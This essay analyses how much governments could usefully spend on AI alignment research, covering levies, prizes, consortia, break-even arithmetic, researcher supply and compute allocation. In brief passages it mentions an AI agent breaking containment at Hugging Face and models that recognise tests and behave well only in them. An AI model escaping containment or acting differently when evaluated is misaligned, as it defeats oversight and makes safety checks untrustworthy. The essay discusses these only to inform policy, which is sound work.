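Government could instead require each company to spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety, as some leading scientists have demanded. This would cost the public almost nothing. But the company would choose the projects, and it would favor those that also improved its products. It could also relabel existing work as safety research. When China offered tax cuts to companies that spent enough on research, about a quarter of the research spending they reported was relabeled ordinary expenses, according to a 2021 study by Zhao Chen and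 three co-authors. Auditors would find it even harder to separate safety research from other AI research.

A levy avoids this because the company no longer controls the money. Britain has charged gambling companies one since April 2025, at up to 1.1 per cent of what they win from customers, and a fifth of the proceeds goes to research. Before then, the companies chose how much to give to research and treatment. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the $725 billion that the four technology companies plan to invest would raise $725 million, nearly four times the $185 million counted earlier. Legislators would have to pass the levy and then resist spending the proceeds on something else. They would also have to decide who owes it, since some companies that train frontier models rent their data centres from others.

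Liability law gives AI companies a reason to prevent harm, because they can be sued for the damage their systems do. It also doesn't require anyone in government to decide which research is best. But the incentive doesn't extend to damage beyond what a company owns. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to worry about the last $450 billion. Lawsuits may also discourage a company from looking for faults, because its own test results could be used as evidence against it.

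Insurers can sometimes solve this second problem. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes the results even when they embarrass the manufacturer. The insurers benefit because safer cars lead to fewer claims. But car insurers have records of millions of crashes to work from. No insurer has a comparable record for AI disasters, and the worst disasters might bankrupt the insurer as well.

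With a prize or a purchase commitment, the government pays only for success. The US Army Air Corps bought aircraft this way before the Second World War, according to a comment by RAND economist Charles Hitch printed with Arrow's paper. The Air Corps described the aircraft it wanted, companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the winner of the flying trials got a production order while the losers got nothing. By the time Hitch wrote, a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, more than any aircraft company could risk. Frontier AI companies could risk that much today, though universities could not.

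Judges of alignment methods have no test equivalent to the Air Corps flying prototypes to see which was best. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ways to make a model accurately report the information it has. It received 197 proposals, and its researchers judged them by looking for cases in which each idea would fail. The centre paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem. Kraprayoon recommends purchase commitments only where there are clear technical milestones, and gives secure computing facilities for large training runs as an example.

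Companies could also pool their money. Frazier and Rozenshtein recall that Congress put nearly $1 billion into a joint research project, Sematech, when American chipmakers fell behind Japan. Fourteen companies founded Sematech in 1987. Members contributed about 1 per cent of their chip sales, within limits, and DARPA matched them with roughly $100 million a year. The members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they didn't want to show one another their best ones, so Sematech concentrated on helping their equipment suppliers, which they all relied on.

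American chipmakers recovered in the early 1990s, and Sematech gave up federal money after 1996. How much Sematech contributed to the recovery is still disputed. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in 1996 that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by about 9 per cent. They thought members were probably avoiding duplicated work, which is one of the purposes of a consortium. A similar saving in AI safety research would be welcome only if the companies put the money back into safety.

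Kraprayoon proposes an AI consortium led by DARPA and NSF. Companies would contribute computing power and access to their models. In return, they would get help from government-funded researchers, early access to results and the right to use those results commercially. Companies might share safety methods more willingly than Sematech's members shared manufacturing secrets, because a serious accident at one company would hurt them all. But they would be just as reluctant as Sematech's members to share safety methods that also improve their products.

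The leading companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which set up a research fund of just over $10 million with several charities in 2023. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the forum can lawfully work on matters such as testing methods, but that its members could break antitrust law if they agreed on when to release models. The Defense Production Act offers a way around this by allowing the president to sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and giving participating companies a legal defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose.

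A consortium is poorly suited to funding research that its members would rather not see, because they help set the agenda. The Alignment Project has largely avoided this weakness, since Britain's AI Security Institute runs the selection. OpenAI says its gift funds more of the projects that had already passed expert review and that it had no influence over the choice, though it remains free not to give again.

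## How much money would match the problem?

People who want governments to spend more on alignment often say that funding should match the scale of the problem, but they mean different things by it. Some want alignment to get a share of national output similar to that spent on the Apollo programme, which averaged about 0.2 per cent. Others want safety to get a fixed share of all AI research spending. A few want budgets in proportion to expected harm, so that a risk half as bad as war would get half as much money as the military. Most economists would say a government should keep spending until the next dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

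Only the economists' rule is a sound way to set the budget, because only that rule depends on what the money achieves. Apollo's share of GDP reflects what it cost to land on the Moon in the 1960s, and aligning an AI system could cost far more or far less. A fixed share of AI research spending rises whenever companies spend more on making models powerful, whether or not alignment researchers can use the extra money. Expected harm is a better basis, but it doesn't account for whether money can reduce the risk. If astronomers found that a nearby star might explode and kill everyone, the expected harm would be enormous, but the budget for preventing the explosion should be zero because no amount of money could prevent it.

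### A break-even calculation

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether, say, a road safety rule is worth its cost. At that price, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, over 100 times the country's annual output. A 1 per cent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $34 trillion. Spending to reduce the risk is justified up to this limit:

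probability of catastrophe × share of that risk removed × value of the loss

If a programme removes one thousandth of the risk, it saves 3,400 lives on average, and at $10 million each the limit is $34 billion. If it removes one hundred-thousandth, the limit is $340 million. The same danger can therefore justify a large federal programme or a medium-sized grant scheme, depending on how much of the risk the programme removes.

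The result therefore depends mostly on the share of the risk removed, which nobody has measured. Researchers can't count AI catastrophes before and after a grant the way a highway agency counts crashes before and after it puts up a barrier. They can count other things, such as flaws found in test models, but they don't yet know how far success on those measures lowers the chance of a disaster. People also disagree about the probability of catastrophe, but surveys at least provide estimates of it.

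A programme can be worth more than it costs overall and still be too big. If the first $1 billion removed one thousandth of the risk, the second a ten-thousandth and the third a hundred-thousandth, all three would cost $3 billion and be worth $37.7 billion. But the third billion would be worth only $340 million, so the government should stop after the second.

### Charles Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones builds a fuller version of this calculation, starting from Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in lost economic activity during the pandemic. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was much higher, at 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question. Jones uses 1 per cent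 in his main case. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death.

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Money can remove at most half of the risk. Spending equal to a year's GDP removes half of this removable risk, another year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains, and so on. Jones chose these numbers as plausible starting points, since no data exist. He gives no weight to future generations.

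With these assumptions, Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on reducing AI risk every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He then changes one assumption at a time. This share falls to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5 per cent if people care about one future generation as large as the present one.

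Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2 per cent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. The best share was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones told him he couldn't give the exact number but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

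Jones's March 2025 draft seems to contain a mistake. Its equation includes the effect of ten years of spending on the risk but appears to include the cost of only one year. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 per person, so the programme would cost about four times what it is worth.

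With spending charged for all ten years and the rest of Jones's main case unchanged, the best amount at a 1 per cent risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the lower of the two survey medians, the best share is 8.3 per cent of GDP, and justifying the 15.8 per cent in Jones's main case takes a 10 per cent risk. Someone who accepts the surveys can therefore defend his very large sums, but someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent cannot, unless spending is more effective than Jones assumes or future generations count. With one future generation included, the best share at a 1 per cent risk is about 2.7 per cent.

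None of this shows that governments should spend nothing today. Jones's assumptions imply that the first $1 billion would remove only about one ninety-thousandth of the risk, a reduction worth $380 million. His curve had to cover spending on the scale of whole economies, so the hundredth billion removes almost exactly as much risk as the first. But in most fields the first researchers take the easiest and most important problems, so the first billion is usually worth much more than later ones. If the first $1 billion spent on alignment removed even one ten-thousandth of a 1 per cent risk, that reduction would be worth $3.4 billion.

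### Comparing alignment with the military

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, Knight Lee puts the American military budget at about $800 billion and AI safety funding at about $0.1 billion, a ratio of 8,000 to one. He argues that anyone who supports that ratio must also believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than the risk from war.

Lee assumes that the military risk to a powerful country is at most equivalent to an 8 per cent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. One 8,000th of that is 0.001 per cent. The median AI expert in the surveys he cites puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 12 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) at 2.1 per cent. A policymaker may be fairly sure that both groups are wrong, but if she sees even a 0.05 per cent chance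 that further study would persuade her the risk is 2 per cent, her estimate today has to be at least 0.001 per cent.

Lee's $0.1 billion is the low end of a worldwide estimate, so the gap for American public money alone would be wider. But most readers who commented on the letter objected to the principle. One called its first step a non sequitur, since the right ratio between two budgets needn't match the ratio between two risks. Another pointed out that a supporter of the current budgets only has to believe that military spending does 8,000 times more for her goals than alignment spending does.

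Lee's rule is correct in the case he describes in a footnote, where a 10 per cent larger budget would reduce each risk by the same percentage. The best budgets are then roughly in proportion to the risks. Jones's model gives the same result, because the best level of spending in it depends on the size of the risk multiplied by how strongly the risk responds to money. With the superforecasters' 2.1 per cent for AI and Lee's 8 per cent for war, the rule would give AI safety about $210 billion a year. If AI risk responded only a hundredth as strongly to money as military risk does, it would give $2.1 billion.

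Lee replies that nobody can be sure AI risk responds so weakly to money. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it responds as well as military risk does, then on average it responds at least half as well. This is a good argument against spending almost nothing, but it can't justify a particular budget, because the 50 per cent is as much of a guess as everything else.

A commenter asked Lee what the money would buy, and he admitted that he didn't know. He gave the example of a country whose enemies have built drone swarms that destroy all its tanks and ships. Lee argued that its generals would not cut the defence budget by 99 per cent just because they had no proven defence. The commenter replied that a budget requires concrete plans. Lee then offered some rough ideas, including better security at AI companies, research grants, and a reserve to compensate workers and businesses if the government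 had to shut AI systems down.

Both of them have a point. A country facing drone swarms would keep paying for research, but it wouldn't order $100 billion of equipment before it knew what worked. Most of the $800 billion Lee uses for comparison pays for soldiers, fuel and existing weapons, and alignment has very few comparable expenses.

### A third of AI research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known demand for a fixed share. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. This covers more than alignment, as the paper's list of research needs also includes reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities, and defending society against misuse. The paper appeared in *Science* in May 2024, and its 25 authors include Yoshua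 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. Their one-third figure is best understood as a statement of priorities, since they don't derive it from any estimate of what the research would cost or achieve, and they say nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time. A fixed share is also practical, because safety funding would grow automatically as companies spend more on capability.

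No company has shown that it meets the demand. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, breaks down the company's use of computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Anthropic would have to raise that share more than fivefold to reach a third. The figure is the company's own estimate for a single week and leaves out salaries. Some safety research needs many people and little computing, so safety's share of spending could be higher.

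The share of staff working on safety also appears small. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a count by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 per cent of more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies called the estimate too low but declined to give their own numbers. Anthropic said all its teams work on safety, so a count of specialists misses many people. The total also includes sales staff and lawyers, which makes the percentage lower than it would be among researchers alone.

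OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That is considerable, but it comes from running a safeguard, so it doesn't count towards a research share.

Public funders don't appear to meet the one-third target either. A third of what NSF invests in AI would be over $230 million a year, about 23 times CAISI's funding ceiling. NSF doesn't publish how much of its AI funding goes to safety, so it could be closer to the target than it appears.

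### The sums people have proposed

Most recent proposals in Congress are far smaller than any of these benchmarks. The table shows what share of a 1 per cent risk one year's spending would have to remove to break even, valuing each American life at $10 million.

| Yearly sum | Where it comes from | Share of the risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | CAISI's current ceiling | 1 part in 3.4 million |
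| $20m | Obernolte's bill (2026) | 1 in 1.7 million |
| $100m | His withdrawn amendment (2026) | 1 in 340,000 |
| $233m | One third of NSF's AI spending | 1 in 146,000 |
| $48bn–$65bn | Average GDP share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo | 1 in 710 to 1 in 520 |
| $123bn | Their GDP share in the peak year | 1 in 280 |
| $310bn | Jones's 1 per cent of GDP (2025) | 1 in 110 |

A very small reduction in risk would justify the sums in the first four rows. An office that tests new models could plausibly remove one part in 340,000 of the risk by finding one serious flaw that the developer had missed. A programme on Apollo's scale would have to remove about one part in 600 every year. It might, but its supporters would need evidence for that, and they currently have none.

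Proposals in the low billions are usually for something other than alignment research. In the Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026), Suresh Garimella opens with the break-in at Hugging Face, then asks Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 and at least $3 billion a year after that for the Genesis Mission. Garimella is president of the University of Arizona and chairs the subcommittee that advises the Department of Energy on the mission. He wants security and validation designed into it from the start, but most of the money would go to supercomputers, data and research teams in fields such as fusion and biology.

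### Objections to the arithmetic

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, admired Jones's paper for taking on an important question with so little data, but doubted several of its inputs. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he notes that doctors could count Covid deaths, while an AI catastrophe is speculative and it is less clear what the safety money would fund. He also quotes critics of the main survey of AI researchers. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI scientists, complained that many of its questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

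If the surveys exaggerate the risk tenfold, the break-even limit is also ten times too high. Even so, a programme that removed one thousandth of a 0.1 per cent risk would be worth up to $3.4 billion. Doubts about the surveys are therefore a good reason to reject Jones's percentages of GDP, but not to keep CAISI at $10 million. Lashkari also mentions that, when nobody knows the odds, governments could instead choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate. That would usually favour more spending on safety, provided the spending works.

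Lashkari's other main doubt is whether safety spending can be separated from AI development. Most of the measures that Bengio and colleagues recommend would also affect how AI develops. Alignment funding could also make AI more powerful and therefore more dangerous, in which case the share of risk removed would be negative. Lee answers that an extra $1 billion for both would multiply alignment funding by five or ten but raise capability spending by at most half a per cent. This comparison is reassuring only if a dollar of alignment research speeds up AI no more than a typical dollar of capability research, and training on human ratings probably sped it up much more per dollar.

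Other risks compete for the money. A $34 billion programme that just breaks even saves 3,400 lives on average. If a programme against pandemics could save lives for $1 million each, the same money would save 34,000. Lashkari suggests comparing AI with climate change, where the forecasts are firmer and the damage more concrete, and puts current American spending on preventing climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. A programme that breaks even is therefore only a candidate for funding. A government should start with the programmes that save the most per dollar, and nobody can say where alignment would rank without an estimate of the share of the risk it would remove.

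A more philosophical worry is that such calculations can justify almost any project, because a large enough loss multiplied by even a tiny chance of preventing it is still a large number. This worry is fully justified for some arguments based on longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to everyone who might live in the future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley accept that one prominent longtermist argument implies that people should reduce the risk of extinction even if doing so requires extreme sacrifices from them. For that reason, they think democratic governments can't base policy on the argument.

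Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. That analysis also puts a ceiling on what a programme can be worth. If only living Americans count, removing the whole of a 1 per cent risk is worth $34 trillion, slightly more than one year's GDP. This ceiling is too high to be much help in setting a budget. Advocates can get almost any figure below it by choosing a convenient share of the risk removed, so an agency that asks for billions should have to explain where its estimate of that share came from.

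### Spending a little to find out

Since the unknown share matters so much, it could be worth paying to learn more about it before committing large sums. Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove one thousandth of the risk if alignment is tractable and none if it isn't. If the chance that it is tractable is 20 per cent, the programme is worth $6.8 billion on average, which is less than it costs, so the government should turn it down.

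But suppose a $200 million study could first find out which is true. The government would then go ahead only in the good case, where it gains $24 billion after costs. A 20 per cent chance of $24 billion is worth $4.8 billion on average, or $4.6 billion after paying for the study. So a programme that isn't worth funding outright can still be well worth investigating, even if the study will most likely show that it shouldn't go ahead.

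This only works if the study is reliable. If it wrongly gave a positive result in half the cases where alignment isn't tractable, the government would often waste $10 billion, and the expected gain would fall from $4.6 billion to $0.6 billion. Models that recognise tests and behave well in them could cause this kind of error.

A government could also learn by waiting, since companies and universities will keep publishing research. Waiting does little harm if the danger is decades away, but if it is close, knowledge that arrives late has less time to be useful. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the effect of timing for a single AI company over 18 months of very rapid progress. Gan assumes that the company starts by giving 5 per cent of its computing power to safety and that the chance of catastrophe at full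 speed is 75 per cent. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, lowers that chance to 51 per cent. If the assumed chance is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

These percentages come from judgements Gan put into the model, as he acknowledges, and they describe a company's computing power, which a government budget doesn't control. The reasoning about timing depends less on the exact figures. The earlier safety knowledge is gained, the more months of risk it can reduce, so knowledge gained in the last month helps very little.

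## Could alignment research use billions of dollars?

If safety knowledge is worth more the earlier it arrives, governments have a reason to spend quickly. But a field can turn only so much new money into useful research at once, a limit that funders call its absorptive capacity. If all of a field's researchers were busy and nobody new could join, doubling its budget would buy about the same research at twice the price. The limit rises over the years as more people finish training and new laboratories open, so a field that would waste $1 billion today might use it well in 2032.

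### Does the money just raise pay?

Most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data to show that federal research money raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If an estimate is 50 per cent too high, a programme that seems to have added 150 researchers added only 100, and the rest of the money went on raises. Companies that got no federal money also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research of their own.

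Moretti and his colleagues, who found that defence research draws in private money, were more hopeful. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes what appears to be an earlier version of their results, in which 10 per cent more public funding led to 4.3 per cent more private research. They also checked pay and employment, and found that companies had hired more researchers rather than only raising the pay of existing ones.

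Public funding is less likely to drive up salaries in alignment than in physics. The federal government employed so many physicists that its spending could move their pay across the whole country. An alignment programme would recruit from machine learning, where companies already set salaries, and even $1 billion a year probably wouldn't change them much. The programme would have to pay those salaries, though. An essay in the newsletter *The Counterfactual* says most senior researchers who work on making models more capable earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, and suggests that funders match this to bring some of them into safety. A raise that moves someone from capabilities work to safety isn't wasted in the way Goolsbee described.

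### The price of changing topic

Scientists are reluctant to change what they study, even for money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, looked at which scientists applied and how far each topic was from their earlier work. He estimates that a scientist would want roughly $4 million in funding to change direction by 30 per cent, a common shift in his data. That is far more than any ordinary NIH grant.

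Myers also compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and on subjects closer to what NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Familiarity with the topic affected who applied much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose work best matched the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. But those who do apply may be unusually productive, and Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, suggests that this may more than make up for the extra cost.

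At $4 million each, bringing 1,000 scientists into alignment would take $4 billion in grants. That estimate is probably too high, because medical researchers train for many years in one speciality, while someone who has trained language models for a living already has most of the skills for testing them. The grants would also pay for research, not just for moving people into the field.

Many AI researchers have been moving into safety. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted nine papers on AI safety in 2019, or 0.3 per cent of the total. In 2026 they have accepted 999, or 8.3 per cent, with one conference still to come. An AI model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so these counts are approximate. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with a readable full text, only about 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. Most of the growth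 seems to have come from people outside the established field.

They have mostly chosen subjects near their old ones, as Myers would predict. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are about interpretability and 457 about training methods for alignment, but only nine are about control and five about model organisms. The true gap may be smaller, because researchers also publish outside these conferences. Still, a funder that offered more money for "AI safety" in general should expect mostly more work on the popular subjects. To get work on the others, it would have to ask for it specifically, and perhaps pay extra.

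### What happened when Congress doubled the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress roughly doubled NIH's budget, from about $13.7 billion to $27 billion. Universities built laboratories and hired scientists, many of whom had to raise their own salaries from grants. When the growth stopped, the new scientists kept applying, and the share of applications that succeeded fell from about 30 per cent in 2003 to about 20 per cent in 2006. Over the next decade, inflation and budget cuts reduced the budget's purchasing power by about a fifth.

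This can happen even if the budget doesn't fall, because earlier grants take up much of each year's money. Suppose an agency's grants last four years and its budget grows by 15 per cent a year, which doubles it in five. In the last year of growth, the agency spends about $30 of every $100 on new grants and the rest on earlier ones. If the budget then stays flat, the next year it spends about $80 of every $100 on earlier grants, which leaves $20 for new ones, a third less than the year before.

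Young scientists suffered most at NIH, since older ones had more experience winning grants and often held several. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded in 2008 that Congress should raise research budgets gradually, and that agencies should consider researchers' careers as well as projects. An alignment programme modelled on Apollo would be especially risky for young researchers, because a mission programme is supposed to end. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 because of a large new programme may finish just as it closes.

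### How many alignment researchers are there?

About 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety research in 2022, and about 600 did in 2025. Another 500 did policy and other non-technical work in 2025. These are rough estimates, and looser definitions of the field produce totals in the thousands. If $1 billion a year were shared equally among the 600 technical researchers, each would have about $1.7 million a year. At the recent pace of doubling every three years, the field would take ten years to grow tenfold.

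Many talented beginners are applying to safety organisations, but the organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise them. If a fifth of the field's 600 researchers can supervise, and each trains three newcomers over two years, the field would gain 360 researchers, or 60 per cent. A bigger budget for salaries wouldn't raise that number. A government could speed up training by paying professors in neighbouring fields to supervise, though some would have to learn the subject first.

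Funders are short of people too. According to the essay from *The Counterfactual*, only 30 to 60 people in the whole field choose grants for a living. Three of them, on Coefficient Giving's technical team, gave away $140 million in a year, or about $47 million each. The essay quotes Julian Hazell, who works there, as saying that his team roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year and thinks each dollar did about as much good as before. The team may be overrating its own grants. But if Hazell is right, the field absorbed about three times as much money from its best-known funder without an obvious drop in quality, and the number of grantmakers limited funding more than the number of good projects did.

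The same essay nevertheless says that AI safety research can't absorb billions, and proposes spending the first billions on media campaigns and lobbying. It offers little evidence for that limit beyond the small size of the field, and it lists ways to raise the limit, including courses for grantmakers and computing clusters for safety work.

### What would experts fund?

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked researchers where extra money would do the most good. They divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 experts, most of whom had written important papers in those areas. Fifty-three took part between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only the areas they knew.

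The experts rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get what they call an area's promise, which has a maximum of 25.

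| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
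| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

The order is unreliable because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third place. The score for monitoring agents is the most reliable, since it had nine raters, and the break-in at Hugging Face has since made that area look like a good choice. The experts also mostly rated subjects they work on, which may be why 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

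Eight other areas scored high on importance, but the experts doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in them. Some involve security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software. The others involve understanding models deeply, including how to get a model to report what it knows, the problem for which the Alignment Research Center offered its prizes. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes over several years.

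Giving each of the survey's 105 areas $10 million over two years would cost $525 million a year, almost three times the $185 million counted earlier. Ten million dollars is too much for the areas that scored badly and too little for the eight hard ones. Nobody asked the experts whether the popular areas could use $100 million each. The survey therefore gives some support to a programme of several hundred million dollars a year, but very little to one of several billion, unless it includes a lot of security engineering.

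### Salaries, computing and access

A large alignment budget could go mainly to people or mainly to computing. The table below uses invented but plausible prices. If an advanced AI chip rents for $2 an hour, renting it for a full year costs about $17,500.

| Programme | Salaries | Computing | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 researchers at $300,000, 10 chips each | $180m | $105m | $285m |
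| 2,000 researchers at $750,000, 10 chips each | $1.5bn | $350m | $1.85bn |
| 2,000 researchers at $750,000, 100 chips each | $1.5bn | $3.5bn | $5bn |

Alignment research could easily spend billions if it needed a lot of computing, but projects vary greatly in how much they need. A theorist may use no chips, while a team that deliberately trains large misaligned models, to see whether others can find the flaw, might use thousands. Barak's view that alignment mainly needs many rounds of experiments implies a large computing bill, while Soares's view that hardly anyone works on the central problems implies a smaller one, at least until someone knows which experiments to run.

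Money alone can't buy the access to the newest models that some alignment research needs. Anyone can pay to use a commercial model, but interpretability researchers need to see its internal workings, and companies decide who may. Outsiders can study models whose developers publish them for download, though these tend to lag behind the best. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments subsidise access to frontier models. Without such access, even a programme with a huge computing budget could end up running expensive experiments on less capable models.

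### Taking computing from customers or from research

The frontier companies already have the chips and the models, so a regulator could try to shift some of their computing to safety instead of buying more. Gan, whose work on the timing of safety research is discussed above, mainly examines which other use of computing should be cut to make room. The hypothetical company in Gan's model starts with 50 per cent of its computing in capability research (making models more powerful), 45 per cent in serving customers and 5 per cent in safety. Its total computing doubles every six months. At full speed, the company goes from an AI system that can automate coding to one that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months.

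Gan assumes that the speed of capability progress rises with the square root of the computing used, so halving capability research's share of computing would slow progress by only 29 per cent. Moving 10 percentage points from capability research to safety would triple safety's share and, by the same assumptions, lengthen the 18 months to a little over 19.

The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of ability arrives, but it also means people live with each dangerous level for longer. Gan separates the risk that builds up every month a model is in use from the risk that comes with each gain in ability. Slowing down increases the first and leaves the second unchanged, while safety knowledge reduces both.

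Customers lose services whether the computing comes from them or from capability research. If it comes from them, they have less computing during the 18 months. If it comes from capability research, they wait longer for the best models and for the chips that the company will free when that research ends. Gan finds that it is better to take the computing only from customers if they would get more than 63.5 per cent of all computing once capability research ends, and to take some from capability research too if they would get less. Their share would rise to 95 per cent if all the freed chips could serve them immediately, and would stay at 45 per cent if none could.

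The answer also depends on how much computing power research uses now. According to one frontier company's own accounts for 2026, at least 73 per cent of its computing spending went on something other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates that when this share is above 64 per cent, capability research is always the cheaper source of computing power for alignment, so this company should take it from there.

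A regulator may not need to know in advance how well safety research will work. In Gan's tests, committing early to fixed shares of computing did little harm, except where safety work also sped up capability. To represent a rival who might otherwise overtake the company, Gan limits both the services customers lose and the delay to any new ability, which can't exceed 12 months. But the company in the model divides only computing. A real company that tripled its safety share overnight would also need people to design the extra experiments, and the model doesn't cover where they would come from.

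### Could AI systems do the research?

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that funders spend $1–50 billion a year on AI safety within two to three years, based on the belief that very powerful AI may be close. It argues that higher salaries and faster hiring would help but wouldn't use that much money in time, so funders should pay for automated research. If AI systems could do the work, funders could get more research by renting chips, and the small number of researchers would matter much less.

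It would still matter as long as people had to check the results. Suppose checking takes a fifth of a researcher's time today and AI systems take over everything else, using none of the researcher's time. Each researcher could then produce at most five times as much, so 600 researchers could do the work of 3,000. That gain would equal about seven years of growth at the recent pace. But once they reached that limit, more chips would only produce more results that nobody had time to check.

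Gan's paper is an example of this division of labour. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft under Gan's direction, and Gan then checked all of it. Economic theory is fairly easy to check, but many alignment results are harder to check than algebra. Automated researchers would most need supervision on tasks with no clear right answer, and Leike's team made little progress on those tasks.

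An automated researcher may also work best on problems with a clear score, such as finding prompts that make a model misbehave. That work is useful, but success at it is weak evidence that the researcher can answer harder questions, such as whether a model hides its aims. A funder could first test whether automated researchers can find flaws planted in a model, and commit billions only if they succeeded.

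### Does money spoil a field that can't check its results?

Some alignment researchers would rather have no funding than public funding. They expect it to produce many projects that have "alignment" in the title and contribute nothing to it. They argue that typical researchers decide what a field admires, because typical researchers review most of the papers and train most of the newcomers. Politicians can't judge the work, so they defer to experts, and after a few years most of the experts would be people who entered the field after the funding began.

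They compare such a field to a forest in an old story. A farmer forces a leprechaun to show him the tree where gold is buried, ties a ribbon around it and goes home for a spade. When he returns, there is a ribbon on every tree. Good alignment research might still get funding in a much bigger field, but nobody could find it.

Cancer research coped with a large increase in funding partly because clinical trials eventually show which drugs work. Alignment has no equivalent test for its hardest problems. The critics accept that interpretability and experiments on trained agents give researchers useful feedback, but they worry that everyone will work on those subjects and neglect the dangers that are hard to measure. The conference papers, with 657 on interpretability and nine on control, fit this worry fairly well.

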